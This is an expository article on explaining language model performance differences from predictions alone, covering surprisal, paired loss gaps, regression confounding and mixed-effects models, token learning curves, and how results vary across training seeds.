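# Attributing language model performance to input and training factors without inspecting internals

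## How a performance difference can be explained from outside the model

A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its developers train it by adjusting its weights, the network's numerical parameters, until it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text. They usually measure success by the loss, an error averaged over many tokens. This average is useful for following a training run or ranking models, but Trott points out in *How a model got its weights* that it combines many phenomena that may have little to do with one another. Two models can have the same average loss on the same text and fail in different places. For example, one might do badly on names that are new to the document, and the other on phrases that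 already occurred two pages earlier.

To explain a performance difference between models, researchers can look inside the networks for the parts responsible, or they can work only from the models' predictions. In the second approach, they find the tokens or test questions on which the models differ, then relate that pattern to what they know about each model: its training data, its size, its architecture (how its layers connect), the number of tokens it saw in training, and its random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights, the order of the data, or both.

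### Surprisal and the paired loss gap

The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. With $x_i$ for the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ for the text before it,

$$\ell_i = -\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

Trott gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and", which continues with "sugar". If a model gives "sugar" a probability of 0.5, the word's surprisal is 0.69 nats (using natural logarithms) or 1 bit (using base two). At a probability of 0.01, the surprisal is 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits. The loss on a text is the mean surprisal of its tokens.

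Now take two models, A and B, and score both on the same token after the same text. The *paired loss gap* is the difference between their surprisals:

$$\Delta_i = \ell_i^{A} - \ell_i^{B} = \log p_B(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \log p_A(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

The gap is positive where B gave the token more probability. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) uses this gap to compare two architectures. It converts a mean gap of 0.04 nats to a probability ratio of $e^{0.04}$, which means B's probabilities are about 4.1% higher in the geometric mean. This increase is relative, so a probability of 0.200 would become 0.208.

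The average paired gap over a whole text equals the difference between the two losses. Equal losses therefore mean only that the positive and negative gaps add up to zero. Sorting the gaps by kind of token shows differences that cancel out in the average.

Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, treats each result as a sum of four terms:

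$$s_{i,m} = \mu + \delta_i + \alpha_m + \gamma_{i,m}.$$

The score $s_{i,m}$ of model $m$ on question $i$ is the sum of the overall mean $\mu$, the question's effect $\delta_i$, which is the same for all models, the model's effect $\alpha_m$, and a remainder $\gamma_{i,m}$. Some questions and some tokens are hard for every model, and this variation in difficulty adds noise to an unpaired estimate of $\alpha_A - \alpha_B$. A paired comparison removes this noise before averaging, because $\delta_i$ cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's on the same question.

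The two models must be predicting the same thing. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ between model families, so a word that is one token for one model may be three for the other. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, avoid this problem by testing only on words that are a single token for every model they study.

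### What a researcher needs to have

Surprisal requires only the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so it can be computed without examining the weights or activations (the intermediate values that a network computes on the way to its prediction). For their token-level analysis, Li and Merrill ran two released models over a set of texts and recorded the probabilities, without training any models of their own.

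Item scores, which record whether a model answered each test question correctly, require even less access to the model. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects, without running any of them, because the benchmark's maintainers had published each model's answer to each question. A commercial service that returns only generated text is sufficient for this kind of analysis, but not for measuring surprisal.

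An explanation also needs descriptions of the text and the models. A *contextual feature* is a measurable property of a token and the text before it. Examples are the token's frequency, whether it has already occurred in the document, and its word class. Linguists separate content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives, adverbs) from function words (such as articles, prepositions, conjunctions and pronouns).

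A feature that comes up again and again in this field is *n-gram probability*, the probability of a word given the $n-1$ words before it, estimated from counts in a corpus. Trott works through the case of $n = 2$, a bigram, with the phrase "that iguana":

$$p(\text{iguana} \mid \text{that}) = \frac{\text{count of "that iguana"}}{\text{count of "that"}}.$$

With $n = 1$ there is no context, and the estimate is just the word's frequency. A larger $n$ gives a more informative context, but more sequences never occur in the corpus, and a raw count would give them a probability of zero. Michaelov and colleagues handle this with Stupid Backoff, which falls back on a shorter context, at a fixed discount, whenever the longer sequence is missing. They take their counts from the corpus on which each model was trained, so they compare the network's predictions with those of simple counting over the same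 data. This is only possible when the developers have released that data.

A *training factor* is a property of how developers made a model, such as its data, size, architecture, number of training tokens or seed. A complete explanation of a performance difference between models A and B links a change in training factors to a change in performance on a kind of token, described by its contextual features. Contextual features alone can show where the models differ but not why, because they are identical for both models at any given token. Since training factors don't vary from token to token, they cannot by themselves explain why the gap is wide at some tokens and absent at others.

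### Regression, and an invented example

The standard tool for relating a gap to features is linear regression, which fits an equation such as

$$\Delta_i = \alpha + \beta_1 X_{1i} + \beta_2 X_{2i} + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ are features of the token, $\alpha$ is the predicted gap when both are zero, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the average change in the gap when $X_1$ rises by one unit and $X_2$ stays fixed. For a yes-or-no feature, it is the difference between the two groups. *Explained variance*, or $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the outcome that the fitted equation reproduces, from 0 to 1. With a single predictor, it equals the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 means the predictor reproduces about half of the variation. A high $R^2$ is not evidence that the predictors caused the variation.

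Suppose B's advantage over A depends only on token frequency and is 0.05 nats on every rare token and 0.01 nats on every frequent one. A researcher who does not know this draws 100 content words and 100 function words from a text and compares the two classes.

| | Rare tokens (gap 0.05) | Frequent tokens (gap 0.01) | Raw mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 content words | 80 | 20 | 0.042 |
| 100 function words | 10 | 90 | 0.014 |

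At a given token frequency, B's advantage is the same for both word classes, 0.05 on rare tokens and 0.01 on frequent ones. Its raw mean advantage is three times as large on content words, $(80 \times 0.05 + 20 \times 0.01)/100 = 0.042$ compared with $(10 \times 0.05 + 90 \times 0.01)/100 = 0.014$, because 80% of the content words are rare and only 10% of the other class are. The raw means alone could be mistaken for evidence that architecture B handles meaning better.

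A regression on word class alone gives content words a coefficient of 0.028 and an $R^2$ of 0.49, a fit many researchers would consider good enough to publish. Adding a second predictor that marks rare tokens reduces the coefficient on word class to zero, gives rarity a coefficient of 0.04, and raises $R^2$ to 1. $R^2$ can reach 1 here because these data, unlike real data, have no noise.

Frequency could be a *confounder*, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so produces or hides a correlation between them, or a *mediator*, a step on the path from cause to effect. Function words come from a small, closed inventory, so each of them has to turn up often. If that is why they are frequent, word class influences frequency, which in turn influences the gap, and frequency is a mediator. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or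 competing predictors* notes that the two causal diagrams are compatible with the same correlations and call for the same statistical test, so the choice between them has to come from knowledge about language, not from the data.

The adjusted comparison shows whether word class makes a difference among equally frequent tokens. The raw comparison shows which words, as they occur in real text, B gains most on, so the raw figure is the better one for forecasting B's loss on a document full of technical nouns. Li and Merrill report both. Adding controls is not a safe default. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2024) describes cases in which an extra variable moves a coefficient away from the effect it is supposed to represent, such as controlling for a mediator when estimating the whole effect.

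### Correlated predictors

In the invented sample, word class and rarity correlate at 0.70. Regression separates their effects by using residuals. *Revealing Facts and Avoiding Biases*, a review of statistical problems in epidemiology, describes the procedure for two predictors. $X_2$ and $Y$ are each regressed on $X_1$, and $\beta_2$ is the slope when the $Y$ residuals are regressed on the $X_2$ residuals. The coefficient on word class therefore depends heavily on the tokens that break the usual pattern, the 20 frequent content words and the 10 rare function words. These are only 30 of the 200 tokens, so the estimate has little data to support it.

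The *variance inflation factor* puts a number on the loss. If $R_j^2$ is the explained variance when one regresses predictor $j$ on all the others, then

$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}$$

is the factor by which correlation among the predictors multiplies the variance of $\beta_j$. For the invented tokens it is about 2. Gregorich, Strohmaier and colleagues (2021), in *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors*, give a far worse case from blood analysis, where the total count of white blood cells and the count of one subtype correlate at 0.982. The factor is 28, and the standard errors are more than five times as wide as they would be without the correlation. Coefficients in that condition can lurch, or come out with an unexpected sign, after a small change in the data.

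Gregorich and colleagues argue against dropping one of two correlated variables when the aim is explanation. For example, estimating the effect of carbon emissions on temperature while allowing for a long-term trend requires both emissions and calendar year in the equation, even though the two correlate at 0.93 and following the usual diagnostics would mean dropping one. In the invented example, dropping rarity brings back the misleading 0.028. Changing the variables sometimes helps. Gregorich and colleagues replace the total cell count with the total minus the subtype count, which keeps all the information and lowers the inflation factor from 28 to 1.8.

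Correlation also makes it impossible to divide $R^2$ cleanly among predictors. A common measure of a predictor's contribution, which *Human-macaque comparisons illuminate variation in neutral substitution rates* applies to genetic data, is the share of the full model's $R^2$ that disappears when one removes the predictor:

$$\frac{R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{reduced}}}{R^2_{\text{full}}}.$$

For the invented tokens, the contribution of word class is 0 and that of rarity is 0.51. The remaining 0.49 is variation that either predictor can reproduce, and the formula assigns it to neither. A claim like "frequency explains half the variance" is therefore incomplete without the other predictors in the regression. This is why Michaelov and colleagues ask whether a model's predictions track word frequency "above and beyond" what 5-gram probability captures. Frequency, n-gram probability and similarity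 in meaning to the context all correlate with one another, so a plain correlation with any one of them might be due to another.

All of this assumes that the researcher has measured the right covariate well. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with the textbook example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. In a simulated summer of 120 days, the two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature correctly reduces the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's subjective ratings of the heat, a noisy measure of temperature, reduces it only to 0.33, which is still statistically significant. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the false effect remained significant 92% of the time after controlling for the ratings.

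A larger sample makes this problem worse, because the regression can then detect smaller associations, including the spurious one that the noisy covariate failed to remove. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 observations, correlations of only 0.2, and a measurement reliability of 0.8 (respectable by the standards of psychology), a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 25%. Token-level studies easily exceed that sample size, and their covariates are often noisy proxies. Frequency in the evaluation text, for example, only approximates how often a word appeared in the training data. Under those conditions, a tiny p-value on an adjusted coefficient is weak evidence of an independent effect, and the size of the coefficient deserves more attention.

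### Control by design

Researchers can control for a disturbing variable statistically by letting it vary, measuring it, and adding it to the equation as a covariate. They can also control for it by design, which means arranging the comparison so that the variable does not vary. The paired gap controls for the text by design, since both models are tested on the same token in the same context. *Matched models* are built alike except for the factor under study, which controls for other differences in training.

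Michaelov and colleagues trained three architectures in this way: a transformer (the dominant design, in which a mechanism called attention gives each position direct access to earlier ones), a state-space model called Mamba, and RWKV, a modern recurrent network that carries information forward in a running state. All three used the same six random seeds and the same tokenizer, and in parallel runs they saw the same sequences at the same steps. Differences in data therefore cannot explain a performance gap between them. This holds even for properties of the data that nobody thought to measure, which covariates are not guaranteed to control for. The match is close but imperfect, since the transformer has 160 million parameters, Mamba 130 million and RWKV 169 million.

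Training models specifically for a comparison is expensive, so beyond modest sizes most researchers must look for a suitable pair among released models. Li and Merrill used two 7-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI, a transformer and a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers, with closely matched tokenizer, data mixture and training recipe. The match was not exact, so the measured gap includes the effect of anything else that differed between the two runs.

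Any two training runs differ partly by chance. Training the same architecture on the same data with a new seed produces a somewhat different model, and researchers have to judge the effect of every other factor against the spread among such repeats. If the gap between two architectures is no wider than the gap between seeds, it is not evidence that architecture made a difference. How to treat the spread depends partly on the research question. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that averaging over seeds treats the details of each run as noise, and that researchers often make this choice without noticing. Someone studying why a particular run went wrong would want the details that the average removes.

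### Fixed and random effects

*A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* (Harrison, Donaldson and colleagues, 2018) describes an error called pseudoreplication. Chicks from one clutch resemble each other, so if an experimenter applies a treatment to whole clutches, counting each chick as an independent observation exaggerates the evidence. The same problem arises with tokens scored by a model from one training run. A million tokens give a very exact estimate of the gap between two particular models, but almost no information about how much that gap would change if someone trained the pair again.

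A *mixed-effects model* is a regression that takes such grouping into account. It combines *fixed effects*, which are ordinary coefficients, with *random effects*, which are terms for groups that the researcher treats as a sample from a larger population of groups. Harrison and colleagues explain the difference with five groups of 100 animals. If group is a fixed effect, the regression estimates the five means independently. If group is a random effect, it treats the five means as draws from a normal distribution and also estimates that distribution's mean and variance. This pulls each group's estimate toward the common mean, an effect called *shrinkage*, which is strongest for groups with few data.

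Whether to treat a factor as a fixed or random effect depends on what the researcher wants to learn. A researcher comparing three named architectures is interested in those three, and so fits architecture as a fixed effect. Random effects suit seeds and benchmark questions, which matter only as samples of all those that might have been used. Mandujano Reyes treats the model as a fixed effect and the question as a random one. That analysis needs a term for the individual question, because a term for the subject area alone would leave the differences in difficulty between questions in the residual, and the benefit of pairing would be lost.

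Shrinkage is useful when there are many groups and little data for each. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of multilingual models, covers 7 models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. There are 378 combinations of model and language alone, and a regression with an ordinary coefficient for every pairwise combination would fit noise. Random effects pull the poorly supported estimates toward zero. They can also apply to slopes. *DEPART* gives each model its own coefficient for fertility, the average number of tokens a tokenizer splits a word into, because splitting may harm one model more than another.

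Harrison and colleagues recommend at least about five groups for a random effect, because with fewer the estimated variance between groups may collapse to zero or be badly wrong. Benchmarks have thousands of questions, but few language model studies train as many as five seeds per architecture, and even five give only a rough estimate of how much runs differ.

### The question about components

*Component-level interpretability* explains behaviour through parts of the network, such as individual neurons, subnetworks, or attention heads (the units through which a transformer draws on earlier positions). Researchers usually test such an explanation by altering the part. Trott and a co-author, for instance, studied which parts of a model determine the meaning of an ambiguous word like "lamb" in "marinated lamb". They looked for heads that connect "lamb" to "marinated", disabled them, and compared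 the damage with that from disabling heads at random. Researchers working from outside the model instead compare how well models perform on different inputs and after different kinds of training. Their results narrow the search for a mechanism, though several mechanisms could produce the same pattern of performance differences, and Li and Merrill make no claim about particular layers or heads.

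## Which features predict how a token is learned: one million tokens in five training runs

A model's surprisal on a given token changes during training. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked this change for one million tokens in each of five training runs and asked which contextual features predict it.

All five models had the same architecture, size, tokenizer and training data, so the study mainly explains why tokens differ from one another. Only one of its measures compares models. Each model had only 124 million parameters, like the original GPT of 2018, and Chang and colleagues did not expect them to write as well as larger models.

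### The five runs

Each model is a transformer built like GPT-2, which OpenAI described in 2019. Chang and colleagues trained each one on 5.1 billion tokens of English from OSCAR, a corpus of web pages. Training lasted a million steps, or about 33 billion tokens, so each run passed over the data between six and seven times. Each run had its own random starting weights and its own shuffle of the data.

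They saved 222 checkpoints, or copies of the model, in each run, spaced 100 steps apart at the start of training and 25,000 apart at the end. They then drew 100,000 sequences from text that the models had not trained on, chose ten tokens in each, and computed each token's surprisal in bits at every checkpoint, which gave about 1.1 billion values. A token's *learning curve* is its 222 surprisal values from one run, plotted against the training step.

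After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained "of the first". Around that point, the models' surprisals correlated most closely with those of a unigram model, which predicts each token from its frequency alone. The correlations with 2-gram to 5-gram models peaked later, in order of length. Michaelov and colleagues have since looked for the same sequence in other architectures.

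The curves for individual tokens often rise or fall suddenly, at similar points in every run. For the median token, the curve from one run was closer to the same token's curve from another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. The runs saw the data in different orders, so a jump that recurs at the same step cannot come from the text in one particular batch. Chang and colleagues infer that models can learn some things only after learning others.

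A simpler explanation also fits the evidence. In shuffled data, a rare pattern appears at about the same average rate in every run. If a model needs a certain number of examples to learn the pattern, all five models will learn it at about the same step, whatever else they have learned. The runs also shared a schedule for the learning rate (which scales each weight update), and this too could produce changes at the same step.

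### Five measures of a learning curve

Chang and colleagues summarize the curves with five measures. For three of these, they first smooth each curve with a generalized additive model, which here joins 25 short segments into one line.

| Measure | Definition | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | Mean surprisal over the last quarter of training | 0.98 |
| Variability across steps | Standard deviation of surprisal over the last quarter of training | 0.65 |
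| Age of acquisition | Logarithm of the step at which the smoothed curve first passes halfway from chance to its own minimum | 0.84 |
| Forgettability | Sum of all the rises in the smoothed curve | 0.79 |
| Variability across runs | Mean squared distance between the smoothed curves of each pair of runs | 0.80 (between sets of three runs) |

The vocabulary has 50,004 tokens, so a model that guessed at random would have a surprisal of $\log_2 50{,}004 \approx 15.6$ bits on every token. If the smoothed curve for a token has a minimum of 3 bits, the token's age of acquisition is the logarithm of the step at which the curve first falls to 9.3 bits. If the curve drops from chance to 4 bits, climbs to 7 and then drops to 3, the token's forgettability is 3.

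A token's surprisal can rise without the model becoming worse, because the model may have moved probability from that token to other words that fit the context just as well.

The five measures all correlate positively with one another, some only weakly. Forgettability correlates with final surprisal at 0.62 but with age of acquisition at only 0.14. Chang and colleagues found 269 tokens with very high forgettability and very low final surprisal. For 92% of these, surprisal rose suddenly by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. Another 32 tokens had very low forgettability and very high final surprisal. For 78% of them, surprisal stayed within 20% of its starting value, so the model had learned little that it could forget.

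### Six predictors and the order of entry

For each measure, averaged over the five runs, Chang and colleagues fitted linear regressions to all one million tokens. They added six predictors in this order:

1. the log-frequency of the token in the training data;
2. its 5-gram log-probability, given the four tokens before it;
3. the logarithm of the number of tokens in the context;
4. the mean log-frequency of the tokens in the context;
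5. contextual diversity, the number of different tokens that occur shortly before the token in the training data, adjusted for its frequency;
6. part of speech, along with whether the token is the first, a middle, the last or the only piece of its word.

After each addition, they recorded the increase in adjusted $R^2$. The adjustment penalizes extra predictors, but it is negligible with a million observations.

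The order matters because when two predictors overlap, the one added first gets all the variation that either could explain. In the previous section's invented example, word class gets 0.49 if added before rarity and 0 if added after, although the final regression is the same either way.

Frequency and 5-gram probability are substantially correlated (0.632), so Chang and colleagues *residualised* the second on the first. They predicted 5-gram log-probability from log-frequency and kept only the prediction errors. A token like "York" after "the city of New" has a large positive error, because it is much more probable there than would be expected from its frequency.

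Residualising does less than many researchers expect. *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does* (Wurm and Fisicaro, 2014) tested it on sentence reading times, using two predictors that correlate at 0.696: the number of words and the number of new arguments (items such as people or things newly mentioned). Replacing the word count with its residual left the word count's coefficient and standard error exactly as they were in the ordinary regression with both predictors. The number of new arguments, which had not been significant in that regression, became significant because all the shared variance was now attributed to it.

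Similarly, the frequency results in Chang and colleagues' regressions do not control for 5-gram probability. Chang and colleagues also report that every variance inflation factor is below 1.1, which they take as a sign that the directions of the coefficients are safe to interpret. Residualising guarantees part of that result, since it removes the correlation between the two main predictors. The original correlation of 0.632 was not a problem anyway, because it corresponds to an inflation factor of only about 1.7.

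### What the features explain

The first row gives the $R^2$ for frequency alone, and the rows below it give the increase from each further predictor.

| Predictor | Final surprisal | Variability across steps | Age of acquisition | Forgettability | Variability across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.268 | 0.248 | 0.763 | 0.083 | 0.195 |
| 5-gram probability (residual) | +0.325 | +0.050 | +0.001 | +0.149 | +0.042 |
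| Context length | +0.007 | +0.005 | +0.001 | +0.002 | +0.005 |
| Context frequency | +0.001 | +0.006 | +0.001 | +0.010 | +0.012 |
| Contextual diversity | +0.003 | +0.000 | +0.000 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Part of speech and position in word | +0.009 | +0.006 | +0.014 | +0.028 | +0.026 |
| Total explained | 61.2% | 31.5% | 78.1% | 27.2% | 28.1% |

The models learned frequent tokens earlier, predicted them better by the end of training, and forgot them less. Their surprisal on these tokens also varied less, both between late checkpoints and between runs. Tokens with higher 5-gram probabilities had lower final surprisal, less forgetting and less variability, even when compared with equally frequent tokens.

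The published figures allow a rough calculation of what the opposite order of entry would have given. Write $r$ for the correlation between the two predictors, $R_1^2$ for the share of frequency, and $R_2^2$ for the increase from residualised 5-gram probability. When both coefficients have the same sign, 5-gram probability alone would reproduce

$$\left(r R_1 + \sqrt{1-r^2}\, R_2\right)^2.$$

For final surprisal this is $(0.632 \times 0.518 + 0.775 \times 0.570)^2 \approx 0.59$, almost exactly the value for the two predictors together. Frequency would add almost nothing if it were added after 5-gram probability, so the 0.268 in the table is not evidence that frequency matters for final surprisal independently of 5-gram probability. The same is true of forgettability.

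For age of acquisition, however, the two coefficients have opposite signs, so the formula has a minus instead of a plus, and 5-gram probability alone would reproduce about 0.28. Frequency would still add about 0.49, so its relationship with the timing of learning does not depend on the order in which the predictors are entered.

The other predictors add little. Tokens in longer contexts tend to have lower surprisal, but they are learned later and less stably. Chang and colleagues suggest that what a model learns from a very specific context may not carry over well to others. Tokens in contexts of common words tend to be learned earlier and more stably but have higher final surprisal, perhaps because everyday contexts allow more continuations.

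Part of speech never increases $R^2$ by more than 0.028, but it entered the regression last, after frequency had accounted for any variance the two share. Particular groups can also differ considerably when the increase in $R^2$ is small. For example, with the other predictors held fixed, final surprisal is about one bit lower on nouns than on adverbs.

The six predictors leave about 70% of the variation unexplained for forgettability and both kinds of variability. Chance differences between runs account for only a small part of that. Variability across steps has a correlation of 0.65 between single runs, but the regression uses the average of five runs, which has a reliability of $5(0.65)/(1+4(0.65)) \approx 0.90$ by the Spearman–Brown formula. About 90% of the variation in that average is therefore repeatable, and the features explain 31.5%. Most of the rest must come from stable properties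 of the tokens and their contexts that these predictors miss, or from nonlinear relationships.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether each predictor improved the fit, and every test gave $p < 0.0001$. With a million observations, an increase in $R^2$ of about 0.000015 is enough for a predictor with one coefficient to reach that threshold. Contextual diversity meets it as a predictor of variability across steps, even though its contribution there rounds to 0.000. *Too Big to Fail*, a commentary on information systems research, warns that p-values go quickly to zero in very large samples and can lead researchers to claim support for results of no practical significance.

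The million tokens are not independent observations, because they come from 100,000 sequences and frequency has at most one value for each of the 50,004 items in the vocabulary. Correcting for this would make the p-values larger, but they still would not measure how important each feature is, so Chang and colleagues rely on $R^2$.

### Why models seem to learn improbable continuations early

The coefficient for 5-gram probability has an unexpected sign. Among equally frequent tokens, those with a *lower* 5-gram probability have a slightly earlier age of acquisition, as if the models learned unlikely continuations before likely ones. The effect adds only 0.001 to $R^2$, but the reason for it exposes a weakness in the measure.

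The halfway point depends on how far the token's own curve falls. If the model barely improves on a token and its minimum surprisal is 15.0 bits, halfway between chance and this minimum is 15.3 bits, so the token counts as acquired after a drop of 0.3 bits. That can happen very early, while the model is learning rough word frequencies. For a token with a minimum of 3 bits, surprisal has to drop by more than 6 bits before the token counts as acquired.

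Chang and colleagues examined the 122 tokens in both the lowest 1% for 5-gram probability and the earliest 1% for age of acquisition. On 89% of them, the models reached their lowest surprisal within the first 1,000 steps, then surprisal rose by more than 2.5 bits and fluctuated for the rest of training. On 96%, the models never improved on chance by more than 5%, or about 0.8 bits. The models therefore hardly learned these tokens, despite their early ages of acquisition. This check covers only extreme cases, so it makes the explanation likely for the whole million tokens but doesn't prove it.

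Defining acquisition by surprisal relative to chance probably also contributes to the high $R^2$ of frequency for age of acquisition (0.763). A token that makes up 1% of the text has a surprisal of 6.6 bits under a unigram model. If its eventual minimum is 3 bits, the model passes the halfway point between chance and that minimum, 9.3 bits, as soon as it has learned the token's frequency, without using the context. A token that occurs once in a million has a unigram surprisal of 19.9 bits, which is worse than chance, so its curve cannot reach halfway until the model uses context.

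Researchers still use ages of acquisition of this kind. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) derives them from a threshold on the learning curve, following earlier work by Chang and Bergen. A fixed threshold avoids the problem with unlearned tokens. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tests models on facts by comparing the log-probabilities of the right answer and a paired alternative. It dates acquisition to the step after which the right answer's advantage stays above a fixed value, so a fact the model never learns has no date. N-gram counts in the corpus still predicted the timing.

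Low surprisal may not be the right sign of learning, whatever the threshold. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) objects that surprisal is almost identical to the training objective, and that it measures how well a model predicts a word in context, not whether the model has learned that the word exists. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reach equal surprisal by different strategies, and that the best possible surprisal is usually above zero because most contexts allow several continuations.

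### Smooth averages and abrupt tokens

The average loss fell smoothly, apart from a small, temporary rise in one run, while the loss on individual tokens fluctuated. Later work examined this contrast. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) groups examples by how their losses change, to find advances that the average hides. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) proposes that the decline in average loss slows because weight changes that help with some examples increasingly harm others.

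In June 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, used token-level curves to explain the shape of the average itself. Average loss tends to follow a power law, falling quickly at first and then ever more slowly. They fitted the loss on each token $i$ at training step $a$ with an S-shaped curve,

$$\ell_i(a) \approx b_i + \frac{\Delta_i}{1+e^{\lambda_i(a-\tau_i)}}.$$

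The loss starts on one plateau and drops by $\Delta_i$ to another, $b_i$. The *learning time* $\tau_i$ is the midpoint of the drop, and $\lambda_i$ is its steepness. Unlike Chang and colleagues' halfway rule, this fit gives the size of the drop as well as its timing, so an analyst can distinguish a token learned early from one that barely improved.

Suppose the loss on every token drops once, abruptly and by the same amount, with half of the tokens dropping in the first thousand steps, a quarter in the next two thousand, and an eighth in the next four thousand. The average loss over many tokens will look like a smooth curve that gradually flattens, although the loss on no single token falls gradually.

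Wang and colleagues found something close to this pattern. When they aligned the drops at their midpoints, the average drop had nearly the same shape early and late in training, and in web text, mathematics and code. How fast the average loss fell at any point therefore depended mainly on how many tokens were in transition then. Many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer later, roughly following a power law.

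Their evidence comes from larger models than Chang and colleagues studied. The main run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. Another 110 runs varied the amount of data or the model size, up to about 6 billion parameters. The same decomposition worked with either data or model size on the horizontal axis instead of the training step.

The models again learned frequent tokens earlier. Context had a clearer effect than in Chang and colleagues' study, probably because the two studies measured it differently. Chang and colleagues counted the tokens of context available, up to 128. Wang and colleagues measured how many tokens of context a model needed to recover 90% of its performance with the full context. Learning times rose steadily with this number, including for tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of context.

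A good match to the average does not prove that each token moves in a single step. Errors on individual tokens can cancel in the mean, and fitting an S-shaped curve to almost any declining series will produce a midpoint and a steepness. Wang and colleagues describe the curve as a simple way to extract the main change from noisy data, and do not claim that learning follows it exactly.

Experiments with controlled data are more persuasive. A model was trained on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, where longer expressions are harder, and the loss was computed only on the answer. For most answers, the loss stayed near chance level for a while and then dropped almost to zero, first for the short expressions. With equal numbers of each length, the average loss fell nearly in a straight line rather than as a power law.

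They also used learning times from ordinary text to choose training data. When a 290-million-parameter model reached step 2,000, they increased the share of samples whose tokens mostly had learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Validation loss then fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

The fitted curve has a single step, either down or up, so it cannot represent the tokens that Chang and colleagues' models learned, forgot and learned again.

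## What changes when only the random seed changes

The five GPT-2-style runs differed only in their seeds, yet they often produced different results on the same token. Studies with more repeated runs show how much results vary between seeds and on which tokens they vary most.

### What a seed controls

When developers train a language model from scratch, the random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training text. When they *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on a narrower task, most of the weights already have values. The seed then determines the order of the examples, the starting values of any added weights, and which parts of the network dropout disables during training.

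Two runs with the same seed, data, settings and hardware can still produce different scores. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) point out in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* that processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order. The rounding errors then differ, which can change the scores.

To include the effect of the run, Mandujano Reyes's equation for a model's score on a question needs one more term:

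$$s_{i,m,j} = \mu + \delta_i + \alpha_m + u_{m,j} + \varepsilon_{i,m,j}.$$

Here $\alpha_m$ is the effect of architecture $m$, and $u_{m,j}$ is the luck of its run $j$, with variance $\sigma_u^2$. If a researcher trains each of two architectures $k$ times and tests every run on the same $N$ questions, the estimated difference between the architectures has a variance of

$$\frac{2\sigma_u^2}{k} + \frac{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{kN}.$$

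Adding questions shrinks only the second part, and a confidence interval computed from the questions alone leaves out the first part. With one run per architecture, $\alpha_m$ and $u_{m,1}$ always appear as a sum, so no analysis of the scores can separate them.

Using the same seed for both architectures does little to control for seed effects, because their weights have different shapes and the same random numbers give them unrelated starting points. Both can still be trained on the same data in the same order. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) did this for models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. But they trained each size only once on each version of the data, so the suite could not be used to measure how much repeated runs differ.

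### Fifty Pythia runs

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, supplied the missing repeats for the small models. They trained nine new runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), which makes ten per size with the existing ones. Each run had 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens, and the team released 154 checkpoints from each.

A new seed changed both the starting weights and the batches. The training software shuffles documents before joining them into fixed-length sequences, so each run trained on sequences that no other run used. Because the weights and batches changed together, the results do not show how much of the variation came from each.

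Average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was similar across seeds, and larger models did better than smaller ones wherever the task was easy enough for any of them to beat guessing. The individual answers were much less alike. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models choose the same option and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On two science benchmarks, kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there. If the answers were spread evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two runs chose the same option on 62.5% of the questions. Models with nearly the same accuracy, built in the same way from the same corpus, would then give different answers to more than a third of the test.

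Each finished model's agreement with its own checkpoints from between steps 1,000 and 10,000 was also about 0.5. A finished model therefore resembled a finished model from another seed about as much as it resembled itself less than a tenth of the way through training. The early peak in agreement between seeds is not a sign of shared knowledge, because the models may have preferred the same wrong answers at that point.

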